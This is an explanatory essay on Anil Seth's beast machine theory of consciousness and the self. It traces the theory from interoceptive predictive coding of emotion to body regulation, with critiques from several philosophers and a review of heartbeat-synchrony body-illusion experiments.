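# Anil Seth's beast machine theory of consciousness and the self

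## The first version: emotion as the brain's prediction of the body (2011–2013)

The beast machine theory is an account of consciousness and selfhood by Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who directs the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science. Its central claim is that the experience of being a self comes from the brain's continuous prediction of the state of its own body, and that brains make these predictions to keep the body alive. On this view, an emotion such as fear is a kind of perception of the heart, lungs, gut and blood instead of the outside world. The name recalls René Descartes, who held that animals were mere machines.

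Seth's papers from 2011 to 2013 are mostly about how the brain perceives the body. The theory's emphasis on staying alive came later.

### What the theory sets out to explain

The philosopher David Chalmers used the name "hard problem" for the question of why physical processes in a brain come with any experience at all. Science can tackle what he called the "easy" problems, such as how perception and cognition work, without asking why anything is felt. Seth places his "real problem" between the two. Technology Networks' *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks*, reporting on a 2021 talk, describes the task as explaining, predicting and controlling the properties of consciousness through mechanisms in the brain and body.

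Seeing a room and feeling anxious are very different experiences. We see a room as objects laid out in space, while anxiety has no comparable layout and feels bad. Seth told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness*, that different kinds of prediction in the brain could account for such differences. That would not explain why either state is felt at all.

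Seth hopes that the hard problem will dissolve as explanations of this kind accumulate, and he cites biology as a precedent. In The Montreal Review's *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, he compares consciousness with life, whose properties also needed principles to connect them with physics and chemistry. He calls this strategy a gambit, which seems right because the two cases may differ. Organisms reproduce and metabolize, and explaining how they do so leaves nothing more to explain. A follower of Chalmers would reply that experience is not obviously like that.

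### How predictive processing works

The brain receives electrical signals, each of which could have many causes. A patch of light on the retina may come from a small cup nearby or a large one further off. Predictive processing is a family of theories about how the brain settles on one cause.

It starts from a generative model, the brain's probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce sensory signals. Given a current estimate of the causes, the model predicts the incoming signals. The difference between the predicted and actual signals is the prediction error, which the brain uses to revise the estimate so that it fits better. The model is arranged in layers, with abstract expectations in the higher layers and detail in the lower ones. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and passes any remaining error to the layer above. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*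 (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013) points out that the error therefore travels up the hierarchy, rather than the sensory information itself.

"Prediction" here mostly means an estimate of what is happening now, not a forecast. A "belief" here is something that neural activity encodes, and the person may be unaware of it.

Behind the scheme stands Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a prior expectation with new evidence. For a realistic model the exact calculation is usually out of reach. A system that keeps reducing its prediction errors will approximate the answer, which is one reason to think that brains might work this way. (Errors also shrink when the body acts to make a prediction come true. The field calls this active inference, and it became central to Seth's later work.)

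How far an error moves the estimate depends on precision, the inverse of variance: how reliable the brain takes a signal or a prediction to be. Here is a constructed example, with invented numbers and the assumption that both sources of information follow a bell curve. A person is sitting still. The brain's prediction for heart rate is 70 beats a minute, with a variance of 25, while signals from the body indicate 90, with a variance of 100. The precisions are 1/25 = 0.04 for the prediction and 1/100 = 0.01 for the signal. The best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

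(0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × 90) / (0.04 + 0.01) = 74

The same estimate can be calculated as a correction to the prediction. The prediction error is 20 beats and the signal has a fifth of the total precision, so the estimate rises by a fifth of 20, to 74. If the variances are swapped, making the prediction vague and the signal precise, the signal has four fifths of the precision and the estimate is 86. The signal is 90 in both cases. If what a person feels depends on the estimate rather than the signal, two people with identical signals from the heart could feel quite different things.

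By 2012, the general scheme had decent evidence behind it, nearly all of it from vision. *An interoceptive predictive coding model of conscious presence* (Seth, Suzuki and Critchley, 2012) cites a simulation by Rao and Ballard in which a predictive network, exposed to natural images, developed units that responded much as simple cells in the visual cortex do. It also cites Egner and colleagues, who studied how the cortex responds more weakly to a repeated stimulus. This weakening disappeared when they made repetitions unlikely, and so unexpected. But nobody had established an important prediction of the scheme, that separate neurons in different layers of the cortex carry the estimates and the errors.

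### What "controlled hallucination" means

Seth's slogan for this view is that perception is a controlled hallucination. He heard the phrase from the psychologist Chris Frith, and he traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist who described perception as unconscious inference. In *Being You*, Seth (2021) combines the predictive machinery just described with the claim that the content of experience is the content of the brain's predictions. On this view, people never experience sensory signals, only interpretations of them. Seth calls this claim the most important ingredient. It goes further than the rest because someone could accept that the brain works by reducing prediction errors and still doubt that experience corresponds to the predictions alone.

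In the slogan, "hallucination" means that the experience is generated from within, and "controlled" means that signals from the world and the body keep correcting it. Seth does not claim that the world is unreal or that people can see whatever they like. Clark (2019), in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, suggests thinking of hallucination as uncontrolled perception instead, which is perhaps less misleading.

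Two of Seth's examples show why the idea is attractive. A sheet of white paper carried from indoors into daylight still looks white because the brain compensates for the large change in the light reaching the eye. A distorted recording of speech that at first sounds like noise becomes intelligible once the listener has heard the original, even though the distorted recording hasn't changed. These examples show that context and prior knowledge alter what people perceive, but not that predictions determine the whole content of perception. Seth told Rodriguez and Harris that this is "still really a hypothesis".

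### Emotion from James to Schachter and Singer

Seth's contribution in these years was to apply the scheme to interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. His work followed a century of argument about emotion.

William James and Carl Lange proposed that emotions are perceptions of bodily change. On their account, the heart pounds first, and fear is the perception of that pounding. This account has difficulty explaining why similar bodily changes accompany different emotions, and why people's beliefs about the cause of a change affect what they feel. In a 1962 experiment, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected volunteers with adrenaline, which produces marked physiological arousal, and put them with a confederate who acted either irritated or elated. The same drug could produce anger in one setting and elation in the other. Schachter and Singer concluded that an emotion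 has two factors, a bodily state and a cognitive interpretation of it.

Seth likes to illustrate the idea with a study by Dutton and Aron from the 1970s. Male students crossed either a low, solid bridge or a high, rickety one. On the far side they met an attractive woman with a questionnaire, who gave them her phone number. Those who had crossed the frightening bridge were much more likely to call. The usual interpretation is that they mistook arousal from the bridge for attraction. But Seth told Rodriguez and Harris that such results are not evidence for a continual exchange of interoceptive predictions and errors, which is much harder to test.

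Schachter and Singer's two-factor theory involves expectations, but Seth and colleagues argue that it falls well short of predictive coding (the version of predictive processing in which the layers exchange predictions and errors). In the two-factor theory, a bodily state is followed by an explicit thought about it. In predictive coding, interpretation happens at every level. The brain compares bodily signals from moment to moment with its predictions, most of which are nothing like a conscious thought, and the feeling consists in those predictions. The proposal also differs from the familiar observation that expecting pain a minute from now can change how the pain feels.

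### The 2011 model of presence

The first paper to spell this out, which dates from 2011 and appeared in January 2012, was about a narrower topic than emotion: presence, the sense that the world and oneself within it are real. Designers of virtual reality try to produce this sense where it would normally be lacking. People with depersonalisation disorder lose it. They describe their experience as having an "as if" quality, with objects that seem to lie behind glass. They do not usually have delusions, and they know the world is real even though it doesn't feel real. Surveys that Seth and colleagues cite found these symptoms in 1.2 to 2 per cent of the general population in any given month.

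Their model has two linked parts, one for agency (the sense of causing one's own actions) and one for presence. Each contains a state module and an error module. In the presence part, the state module sends control signals to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It also predicts the interoceptive signals that should come back, and the error module compares this prediction with the signals that arrive. The agency part does the same for movements and their sensory consequences, following an older model of Frith's. The agency part sits above the presence part and also predicts how the body will react to the results of action.

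On this model, a sense of presence arises when predictions successfully match informative interoceptive signals. The signals must be informative because, if low prediction error were enough, a brain that received nothing from the body and predicted nothing would have no error and therefore, absurdly, a full sense of presence.

Seth and colleagues propose that interoceptive predictions become imprecise in depersonalisation. They compare this with an earlier account of anxiety by Paulus and Stein, in which interoceptive prediction errors are too strong. They suggest that the anterior insula, the front part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, compares the predictions with the signals. Patients with depersonalisation disorder showed less activity there than healthy people when they looked at unpleasant pictures. In another study, anterior insula activity was higher in volunteers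 who reported strong presence on a virtual rollercoaster. The rollercoaster result is weaker support than it seems, because activity was also higher in visual, parietal and premotor areas and the brainstem.

The model is weakest in its treatment of imprecise predictions. To explain the underactive insula in depersonalisation, Seth and colleagues say that imprecise predictions suppress errors excessively and indiscriminately. But in their account of the Cotard delusion, in which patients believe that they are dead, imprecise predictions fail to suppress errors, which then move up the hierarchy until only a bizarre belief can account for them. Only the second account fits the arithmetic above, where a vaguer prediction gave the bodily signal more influence. The explanation of depersonalisation depends on the first, which needs some further mechanism.

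Seth's group placed agency above presence. According to *Presence Is Reality*, a 2026 review, the researchers who built a later model argued that this reverses the relationship, and that presence serves to generate agency.

The 2012 paper's central anatomical claim, that the anterior insula predicts signals from inside the body, had only indirect support. In one experiment, people who tasted something very unpleasant while expecting something only moderately unpleasant reported less aversion, and their anterior insula responded less. In a gambling task, separate parts of the anterior insula tracked predicted risk and errors in that prediction. These findings make it plausible that the region handles predictions. Seth and colleagues acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that it does so for signals from inside the body, and they described looking for such evidence as a key test of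 the model.

### The 2013 theory of emotion and the self

In the presence paper, Seth and colleagues' model already included a view of emotion as "interoceptive inference". In 2013 Seth made emotion and selfhood the main subject. Seth and Critchley's *Extending predictive processing to the body* (2013), a short commentary, restated the idea, and Seth's *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and the embodied self* (2013) then developed it more fully. In this theory, emotions arise from generative models of the causes of interoceptive signals.

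The theory covers emotion as well as heartbeat perception because it says the brain also estimates what is causing the body's signals. In the earlier made-up example, the brain's estimate of heart rate has jumped to 86. Low levels of the hierarchy deal with the beats themselves. Higher levels look for a cause that would explain the faster heart together with the other incoming signals, such as quick breathing, a flight of stairs underfoot, or a large dog running across the park. Each candidate cause yields predictions, which pass down and are compared with the signals, and the errors pass back up and favour one candidate over the others. The person feels out of breath if "stairs" fits best, and afraid if "dangerous dog" does. The emotion is the best-fitting estimate of what is changing the body and why. The proposed site for comparing predictions with signals is the anterior insula.

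Seth's theory keeps James and Lange's idea that feeling is a perception of the body. It also keeps Schachter and Singer's idea that context matters, because context enters through the high-level causes. It differs more sharply from two more recent accounts that also base feeling on the body. Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds that bodily feelings help guide decisions. In A. D. Craig's model, signals from the body pass from the back of the insula to the front, where a further representation of them becomes available to awareness. Seth and colleagues credit both with real advances but note that work in this tradition still treats interoception as largely "feed-forward", much as older theories of vision treated sight as the detection of features. Seth's theory differs from Craig's in that the content of a feeling comes from the brain's predictions, which signals from the body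 correct, rather than from the signals themselves.

In principle, the two views differ on how the insula should respond to a bodily change that the brain fully predicts. If the rising signals carry the content, a strong change should produce a strong response whether or not it was expected, but if they carry prediction errors, the response should be smaller when the change was expected. In practice, the views are hard to test against each other, because a defender of the feed-forward view can always say that expectation adjusts the response at a later stage.

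Sel (2014), in *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self*, gave the theory an early and broadly favourable assessment. She wrote that the theory was new not in claiming that sensory processing involves predictions, but in extending this claim to the inside of the body, which most accounts had treated as passively sensed. She questioned whether the anterior insula compares interoceptive signals itself. Because it also receives signals from outside the body, it might instead send general predictions to a more specialised interoceptive circuit. Seth also held that selfhood, including the experience of a body as one's own, comes from combining interoceptive with other predictions, but Sel found no evidence yet that processing of the self follows predictive coding at all.

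### Thompson's objections

The most pointed criticism of the wider framework came later, from philosophy. In *Reality is not a controlled hallucination* (2026), Evan Thompson argued that the "controlled hallucination" slogan is nineteenth-century philosophy presented as new science, that it is circular, and that it rests on a category error. Thompson accepts that predictive processing offers a framework for testable models of the brain's role in perception, but he objects to identifying experience with the content of those models.

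Seth would concede most of the complaint about novelty, since he himself credits Helmholtz and Kant. The new step in 2011–2013 was to apply the idea of prediction to the body's internal state, which Thompson's point about Helmholtz doesn't challenge.

The charge of circularity is that if reality is a hallucination, so is the theory that it is one. In *"Reality is a controlled hallucination" is not incoherent*, Westerhoff separates this into two problems. The first is about existence. The brain is part of the world, so if it produces the world, it must exist before it has produced itself. The second is about knowledge. Everything scientists know about brains would also be part of the hallucination, which raises the question of why anyone should trust it.

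Seth's earlier writing contains a good answer to the problem about existence. He says that perception is a controlled hallucination, and perception is not the world. In *Being You* Seth describes it as a fantasy "reined in by reality", which presupposes a reality to do the reining in. The brain that makes the predictions belongs to that reality. What a neuroscientist sees on a scanner screen is a percept of it. Nothing has to produce itself. (Seth has invited the misreading, it should be said: his TED talk has the title "Your brain hallucinates your conscious reality".)

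Knowledge of the brain is indirect, but that does not make it worthless, because an estimate can be accurate if prediction errors keep correcting it. Seth also likes to invoke Kant, and speaks of things that we "don't and cannot have direct access to". His position is consistent if he means only that we know the world through inference. But if he means that we can know nothing of what things are like in themselves, that applies to neurons too, and the theory loses its basis. Westerhoff accepts something close to this second view and gives up realism, treating theories as models for intervening in the world rather than as descriptions of it. Seth would have to give up a lot to follow Westerhoff, because Seth is a physicalist, as SelfAwarePatterns' *Anil Seth’s theory of consciousness* (2021) notes, and wants actual mechanisms in brains and bodies to explain experience.

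Thompson's charge of a category error is harder to answer. He argues that a whole animal perceives in relation to its surroundings, and that locating perception in the brain is like locating flight inside a bird's wings. The best reply available from Seth's work draws on hallucination in the ordinary sense. People on psychedelics see faces and scenes that are not there, so a vivid experience of a thing does not require the thing. Thompson could respond that only an animal with a long history of dealing with real faces could hallucinate one, which seems fair. But that point concerns how the brain acquires its model more than whether the model's predictions determine what the person sees at that moment.

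## From perceiving the body to keeping it alive (2015–2021)

In the 2013 theory, the brain used predictions mainly to work out what was happening in the body and why. From 2015, Seth argued that the brain makes these predictions mainly to control the body so that it stays alive.

### Ashby and the good regulator

The idea came from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of systems that use feedback to reach goals. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), Seth begins the history of predictive processing with the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby rather than with Helmholtz, the usual starting point.

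Ashby held that every organism has essential variables, such as body temperature, blood sugar and blood oxygen, that must stay within limits for it to live. Most of the time simple feedback keeps them there, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. If a variable leaves its limits, a second kind of feedback changes the controller's own settings until the variable returns. Ashby called such systems ultrastable, and he built one, the homeostat, from four connected units. It changed its settings at random until it found some that kept it stable.

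Random search is a risky way to stay alive, and a controller with a model of what it controls can do better. In their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", Ashby and Roger Conant tried to prove the title's claim formally. Seth concludes that, to keep the essential variables within limits, a brain must model the body and the surroundings that disturb it. On this view, perception of the outside world developed because it helps with regulation.

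The theorem alone does not show that the brain makes explicit inferences, because, as Seth points out, the Watt governor also satisfies it. This steam engine device has metal balls that spin faster and rise as the engine speeds up, which closes the throttle. The height of the balls tracks the engine's speed, so the governor counts as an implicit model, but it makes no predictions. Many bodily reflexes might work the same way. Seth argues for explicit inference on the further ground that sensory signals are ambiguous. A racing heart needs interpreting, but it is still unclear how much of the body's routine regulation involves equally ambiguous signals.

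### How a prediction changes the body

Seth worked out the mechanism with Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (2016) starts with an account of movement. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals that muscles and joints would send if the arm were already rising. These predictions are false at first, and reflexes in the spinal cord remove the error by contracting the muscles. Seth and Friston apply the same scheme to the heart, blood vessels and glands. The brain predicts an internal state, which acts as a set point, and autonomic reflexes change the body until its signals match the prediction.

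Suppose that someone is about to run for a bus. Their heart is beating 70 times a minute, and the brain predicts 90. The gap of 20 beats can close from either side, because the heart can speed up or the brain can lower its prediction. In a simple made-up model, the heart closes a share *r* of the remaining gap each second while the prediction closes a share *k*. They meet at

(*r* × 90 + *k* × 70) / (*r* + *k*)

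The value of *k* depends on how much precision the brain gives to the signal from the heart. Suppose *r* is 0.1. If the brain treats the signal as reliable and *k* is 0.4, the prediction and the heart rate meet at 74. The brain has mostly lowered its prediction, and the run begins with the heart beating barely faster than at rest. If *k* is only 0.01, they meet at about 88. So the brain has to give the error signal low precision for a while to change the heart rate instead of the prediction. Afterwards it can restore the precision and check the result.

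Seth and Friston state this requirement for movement and extend it to the internal organs by analogy. Some evidence supports it for movement, since people's sensations weaken during movements they make themselves. But Seth and Friston's own example of low blood sugar seems to point the other way, because in it *precise* interoceptive errors drive the reflexes that release stored glucose. The brain lowers the precision of these errors when it is going to have the person prepare and eat a meal instead. The two claims are compatible if an error can be weighted heavily at the reflex and lightly at higher levels, which in the made-up model means a large *r* and a small *k*. The scheme allows precision to differ between levels, but Seth and Friston do not work this out for the heart.

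The new account also changed the proposed role of the anterior insula, which in the 2012 account compared predictions with signals from the body. Seth and Friston placed it at the top of the hierarchy, with the anterior cingulate cortex and some neighbouring regions, as a source of predictions. They argued that these regions seem better suited to sending predictions than to receiving errors because they lack a well-formed fourth layer, where signals ascending to the cortex normally arrive. This anatomical evidence is suggestive at best, and Seth and Friston acknowledged that there was still no direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions and prediction errors.

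If predictions are set points, a bad one can do physical harm, whereas in the 2013 theory it would mainly have produced a wrong feeling. Seth and Friston describe a speculative account of depression in which hormonal or immune changes make signals from the body noisy, so the brain gives them less weight and relies more on its expectations. Those expectations then regulate the body badly, which produces larger and less reliable prediction errors, and the brain discounts the signals even further. Eventually the person feels exhausted and ill.

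### Homeostasis, allostasis and two uses of prediction

Homeostasis, in the narrow sense, returns a variable to a fixed level after a disturbance. Allostasis keeps the body viable by changing its state before the need arises. For example, the heart speeds up before a run, and blood pressure rises briefly to prevent people from fainting when they stand up. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* treats the two as ends of a continuum. Blood oxygen has to stay within a tight range whatever a person is doing, while blood pressure has to vary a good deal.

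Allostasis can also involve acting on the outside world. When blood sugar falls, in Seth's 2015 account, the resulting error first changes the brain's estimate of the body, and the person feels hungry. The brain does not expect hunger to last, so if it does, errors arise at higher levels too. The body can then break down fat, the person can look for food, or both. The precision of the various errors determines which happens. Seth adds that if the brain came to expect constant low blood sugar, the person might never start looking for food, which might help explain some eating disorders.

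In *Inference to the Best Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Wanja Wiese, Seth named the two uses of prediction. Epistemic inference uses predictions to find out what is there, as when the eyes move to get a better view. Instrumental inference uses them as targets for control. Instrumental inference should dominate inside the body, because exploring there is dangerous. Seth and Friston give the example of raising someone's blood pressure to a dangerous level to see whether it comes down again.

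Seth illustrates the priority of control with a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues built in 2006. The robot had no information about its own shape. It made random movements, ranked candidate models of its body by how well they predicted the resulting signals, and then chose the movements about which the best models disagreed most. It used the winning model to learn to walk. When it lost a leg, its predictions failed, and it built a new model and a new gait. For Seth, the model's accuracy doesn't matter as long as it works. But the robot found a working model by running, in effect, experiments on itself, which is epistemic inference. Seth and Friston concede that the goals of control and epistemic inference are "tightly interwoven", which seems a more careful claim.

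### Why the bodily self does not seem like an object

The name "beast machine" became prominent with *Being a beast machine* (2018), a paper by Seth and the psychologist Manos Tsakiris. They use instrumental inference to explain why the experience of being a body is not much like the experience of an object, and why it seems stable over time.

*We Are Beast Machines* (Nautilus, 2021), an extract adapted from Seth's *Being You*, illustrates the argument about objects with examples. Someone looking at a coffee cup sees a solid thing that exists apart from them. The brain predicts how the view would change if they turned the cup, and it uses these predictions to find out what is there. When a bear approaches, the brain instead predicts how various actions would affect the essential variables. Fear is a perception of the body in the presence of the bear, and it sets off running as well as internal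 actions such as a faster heartbeat. In the 2013 theory, fear was the best explanation of a heart that was already racing, but now it also helps make the heart race. Because the predictions concern how well things are going for the body, the person experiences the situation as good or bad, rather than as a thing with a shape and a back.

Seth uses the example of catching a cricket ball to argue that vision can work in this way too. A good fielder keeps moving so that their angle of gaze to the ball goes on rising, but ever more slowly. This brings them to the catch without calculating where the ball will land. The fielder is controlling how the ball looks, so according to Seth they experience something like its "catchability" instead of its exact position.

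This example is also a problem for the argument. A fielder who is controlling how the ball looks presumably still sees the ball as an object, so control alone would not remove the sense of an object. Experiences can also lack this sense without control. In his reply to Wiese, Seth noted that a clear blue sky and the smell of sea air don't seem like objects either, and he suggested that the brain has few predictions about how such signals would change with action. The same explanation could cover the inside of the body, since people can't move around their own organs. Control better explains why emotions feel good or bad, because a target sets a standard of better and worse, which a guess about a coffee cup does not.

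The argument about the self's stability begins with change blindness, people's failure to notice changes in a scene, particularly slow ones. In *Being You*, Seth says that people have an extreme form of it when perceiving themselves. He explains that we perceive ourselves "in order to control ourselves" (quoted in Goodreads' *Being You Quotes*). This might matter because the brain regulates the body around set points. If it revised its expected body temperature every time the temperature drifted, it would stop correcting the drift. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, describes expectations about essential variables as highly precise and closed to revision by perception. If experience follows predictions, and these predictions hardly change, the self will seem to stay the same.

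This argument is neat, but it covers only part of what people mean by remaining the same self. Set points for heart rate and blood pressure shift all day, so the stability would have to come from tightly regulated variables such as core temperature. The feeling of being the person who started school decades ago surely owes more to memory. Seth and Friston themselves distinguish the experience of having a body from a "narrative" self, which depends on autobiographical memory, and a social self, which depends on how others see us.

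Seth proposes that a ground state of conscious selfhood, a formless feeling of simply being alive, lies beneath moods and emotions. Unlike fear, which is usually fear of something, this feeling isn't about anything outside the body. It is the brain's control-oriented prediction of the body's present and future condition. In 2021 Seth presented it as the "true ground-state", but in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) he says only that "perhaps" there is one. The caution is sensible because a feeling with no shape and no object is very hard to identify in an experiment.

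The theory takes its name from Descartes but reverses his view. Descartes thought that only humans had a rational mind, and that being alive had nothing to do with having one. Seth thinks that humans and other animals are beast machines, living mechanisms that regulate themselves, and that this is why there is any experience of being a self. Seth and Tsakiris write that such experiences arise "because of, and not in spite of" this nature.

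### Regulation in dreamless sleep

*From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (Cea, 2026, *Adaptive Behavior*) challenges Seth and Tsakiris's claim that instrumental inference about the body produces the feeling of being a body. The brain keeps regulating the heart, breathing and body temperature during dreamless sleep, when by most accounts people have no experience. Cea asks why the feeling stops during dreamless sleep if the inference that is said to produce it continues.

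Cea answers that there are two kinds of regulation, and that the conscious kind might have two additional features. The first is that the brain adjusts the precision of interoceptive errors from moment to moment to suit the situation. The second is that it has a model of itself that extends into the future and covers what would happen if it acted differently, which allows simple forward-looking behaviour. Deane had reached a similar view through a different argument. On Deane's account, a felt self requires both choosing actions that will keep the body viable and estimating, across several timescales, how reliably one's actions will bring about the states one needs.

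Seth has a partial defence. His "real problem" is about why experiences have the character they do, and explaining what fear is like does not require explaining when a creature is conscious. The objection is a bigger problem for his account of the ground state. If the feeling of being alive is just a control-oriented prediction about the body, a dreamless sleeper should have it. Seth could say that sleepers do have it and forget, but that would be hard to check. He could instead accept a criterion like Cea's, which has not yet been tested. Staying alive would then explain what the regulation is for, and something else, such as flexible planning, would explain why some of it is felt.

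The same gap appears between species, since bacteria and plants also regulate themselves. In the 2025 article, Seth denies that his view implies that all living things are conscious, but he leaves open what distinguishes the ones that are. He suggests only that some forms of life may not need to combine many kinds of bodily and environmental signals to survive.

### The dark room, the spider and the coral

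The dark room problem is that if brains work to reduce prediction error, the ideal life would seem to be one spent in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens. In *Being You*, Seth answers that living things have to let some things change so that others can stay the same. Someone who stays in the dark room will get hungry, and because the body expects to be fed, starvation produces a large and growing prediction error.

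In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues add a second answer. An animal that reduces error over the long run has a reason to explore now, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. Mathematically, the quantity it minimises over future actions includes one term for meeting its needs and another for gaining information. The letter was a reply to Sun and Firestone, who had complained that such answers merely redefine "surprising" to fit whatever animals do. Seth and his colleagues respond that models of this kind make testable predictions, for example about eye movements. They admit that they may not be able to explain the details of riding rollercoasters and reading poetry, two of Sun and Firestone's examples.

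The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) presents harder cases from biology in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*. He accepts that perception in complex animals may work by prediction, but denies that action exists to serve prediction. A male funnel-web spider, for example, lives in a den and ambushes passing prey. No female will come to him, so he has to leave and face the uncertainties outside in order to mate. Staying home another day would always bring fewer surprises, yet natural selection favours the males that leave.

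Seth's answer in *Being You* doesn't explain this case. The spider in the den is fed and safe, and his essential variables are fine. Curiosity doesn't explain much either, since he leaves to mate, not to improve his later predictions. A defender could say that evolution has given the spider an expectation of mating, which makes staying at home surprising. The formula would then fit the case, but the explanation would come from natural selection, so Sun and Firestone's complaint would still apply.

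Even that argument fails for Godfrey-Smith's other case, coral spawning. Many corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea in response to environmental cues, and fertilisation depends on releasing them at the same time as their neighbours. A coral can do this well or badly, but it never receives a signal that depends on the outcome, so good timing cannot make its later sensory signals more predictable. Someone might reply that the feedback reaches the population, in which genes for good timing spread. Godfrey-Smith answers that "prediction" is then only a metaphor and does not constrain what an individual does.

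Seth can give up the claim that all action serves prediction and keep most of the beast machine theory, which is about emotion and the bodily self in animals with brains. The spider still raises a difficulty for what remains. Seth holds that brains exist most fundamentally to keep organisms alive, and that emotions regulate essential variables. But animals also take risks for mates and offspring, and some of the strongest human emotions concern mates and offspring. Seth himself lists jealousy as an emotion, and it is hard to say which of a jealous person's essential variables is under threat. He could reply that jealousy still prepares the body for action, as fear does. That would explain the pounding heart, but jealousy would still have to serve some purpose other than staying alive.

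## Evidence from heartbeats, body illusions and patients

When Seth set out his theory of emotion and selfhood in 2013, he acknowledged that no experiment had directly confirmed it. The experiments since then bear on three claims. The weakest is that signals from inside the body influence the experience of being a self. A stronger claim is that the brain predicts those signals. Seth's own claim, the strongest, is that the basic experience of being a self consists in such predictions. Most of the evidence concerns only the weakest claim.

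### Heartbeat feedback up to 2013

In *Modulation of emotional appraisal by false physiological feedback during fMRI*, Gray and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of 12 people who judged faces while hearing true or false feedback about their heart rate. Neutral faces seemed more emotionally intense when the sounds falsely indicated that the person's heart had sped up. The right anterior insula responded more to sounds that were out of time with the heart than to sounds in time with it. This would make sense if the region compares the heartbeat with something, but it might simply compare it with the sound, without predicting either.

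Researchers later studied the self more directly using the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen described in 1998. A participant watches a rubber hand while an experimenter strokes it and the participant's own hidden hand at the same time. Many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. They may also judge their real hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is, an error called proprioceptive drift. Both effects are usually weaker when the strokes are out of sync.

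In *Multisensory integration across exteroceptive and interoceptive domains modulates self-experience* (2013), Keisuke Suzuki, Seth, Critchley and colleagues used a visual signal of the heartbeat instead of the brush. Participants wore a headset showing a virtual hand that flashed red either in time or out of time with their own heartbeat. They then rated how much the hand had felt like their own and indicated where they felt their real hand to be. On both measures, ownership was stronger when the flashes matched the heartbeat.

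Timing had no effect when participants moved their fingers and saw the virtual fingers move too. Presumably a hand that moves as intended provides such good evidence of ownership that the heartbeat adds little. People move their hands for much of the day, so the heartbeat may rarely affect whether a hand feels like their own.

Seth and colleagues took the result as support for predictive models of selfhood. It supports the claim that signals from the heart influence body ownership, but it is weaker evidence for prediction, because the brain could detect that the flashes and the heartbeat coincide without having predicted the heartbeat.

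In *Turning Body and Self Inside Out*, Aspell, Heydrich and colleagues (2013) tried a similar manipulation on the whole body. Seventeen people stood with their backs to a camera and saw their own body from behind, surrounded by a flashing outline, as if it were two metres in front of them. They rated whether the virtual body had felt like their own on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.88 when the flashes matched their heartbeat and −0.12 when they did not. For a box-like object of similar size, the averages were −2.29 and −2.41, so heartbeat-timed flashes do not make every object feel like part of oneself.

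The experimenters also led participants backwards with their eyes closed and asked them to return to where they had been standing. On average, people stopped 10 centimetres too far forward, towards the virtual body, after flashes in time with the heart, and 1 centimetre short after mistimed flashes. But individuals varied greatly, with a standard deviation of about 25 centimetres after the matched flashes. The sample was small, and Aspell and colleagues used one-tailed tests for the questionnaire, which make it easier for an effect in the expected direction to reach statistical significance.

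### Replications and failures

The whole-body result has held up better than the others. Heydrich, Aspell and colleagues (2018) reproduced it in *Cardio-visual full body illusion alters bodily self-consciousness and tactile processing* while measuring brain activity, and found that the illusion altered how the somatosensory cortex processed touch. However, many of these researchers had also worked on the original study.

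Faces gave a different result. Porciello, Daum and colleagues (2016), in *Not That Heart-Stopping After All*, blended photographs of participants with a stranger's face and made the blends flash in or out of time with the heart. They then asked how much of the participant's own face each image contained. Timing made no difference in any of three studies. In the first, with 32 women, the Bayes factor was 0.20, which means that the data were five times as likely if timing had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested. The flashing in the first two studies lasted only eight seconds, but extending it to two minutes in the third did not help. (Sel and others did report an effect with faces in 2017.)

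Moffatt, Tsakiris and Finotti reported a more surprising failure in *Hand on Heart* (2023), a preregistered experiment with 42 participants that appeared in full as *With hand on heart* (2024). Tsakiris had co-written the 2018 beast machine paper with Seth. They tapped the participant's finger either as the heart contracted or between beats, and tapped a rubber finger in or out of time with the real one. The ordinary illusion appeared, but the timing of the taps relative to the heartbeat had no significant effect. They concluded that heartbeats may contribute little to the sense of one's body beyond what vision and touch provide.

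That conclusion may go too far. Taps between beats are still regularly timed to the heartbeat, so a brain that tracks this timing could have predicted the taps in both conditions. In Porciello's study, however, the mismatched flashes ran faster or slower than the heart. The 2024 experiment tested whether a tap's timing within each heartbeat matters, which is a narrower question than whether the brain connects the heartbeat with what it sees or feels.

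*The influence of cardiac synchronisation on self-attribution to external objects*, published the same year, studied men and found no effect of heartbeat timing, even when the target was a human palm. Participants assigned pleasant and unpleasant pictures to the targets, a new and indirect measure that may have failed.

Suggestion could also explain some of the positive results. In *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020), Seth, Roseboom and colleagues discuss their experiments on the link between the illusion and hypnotic suggestibility, and question the usual control conditions. Some participants who guess that matched strokes should produce a stronger feeling may come to have that feeling because they expect it. Comparing matched with mismatched strokes doesn't remove this problem, since participants' expectations also differ between the two. Other researchers think such expectations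 play only a minor part.

The heartbeat experiments may be less exposed to this objection than the ordinary illusion. Aspell's participants did not report recognising the flashes as their heartbeat, so they were less likely to have guessed what they were supposed to feel. Some evidence also comes from infants, who know nothing of experimenters' expectations. *An Embodied Cognition Perspective on the Role of Interoception* (Musculus, Tünte and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which five-month-olds looked longer at images moving out of time with their heartbeat than at images moving in time with it. Infants can apparently detect the relation, but the experiment does not show whether it affects what they experience as their own body.

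### The trouble with counting heartbeats

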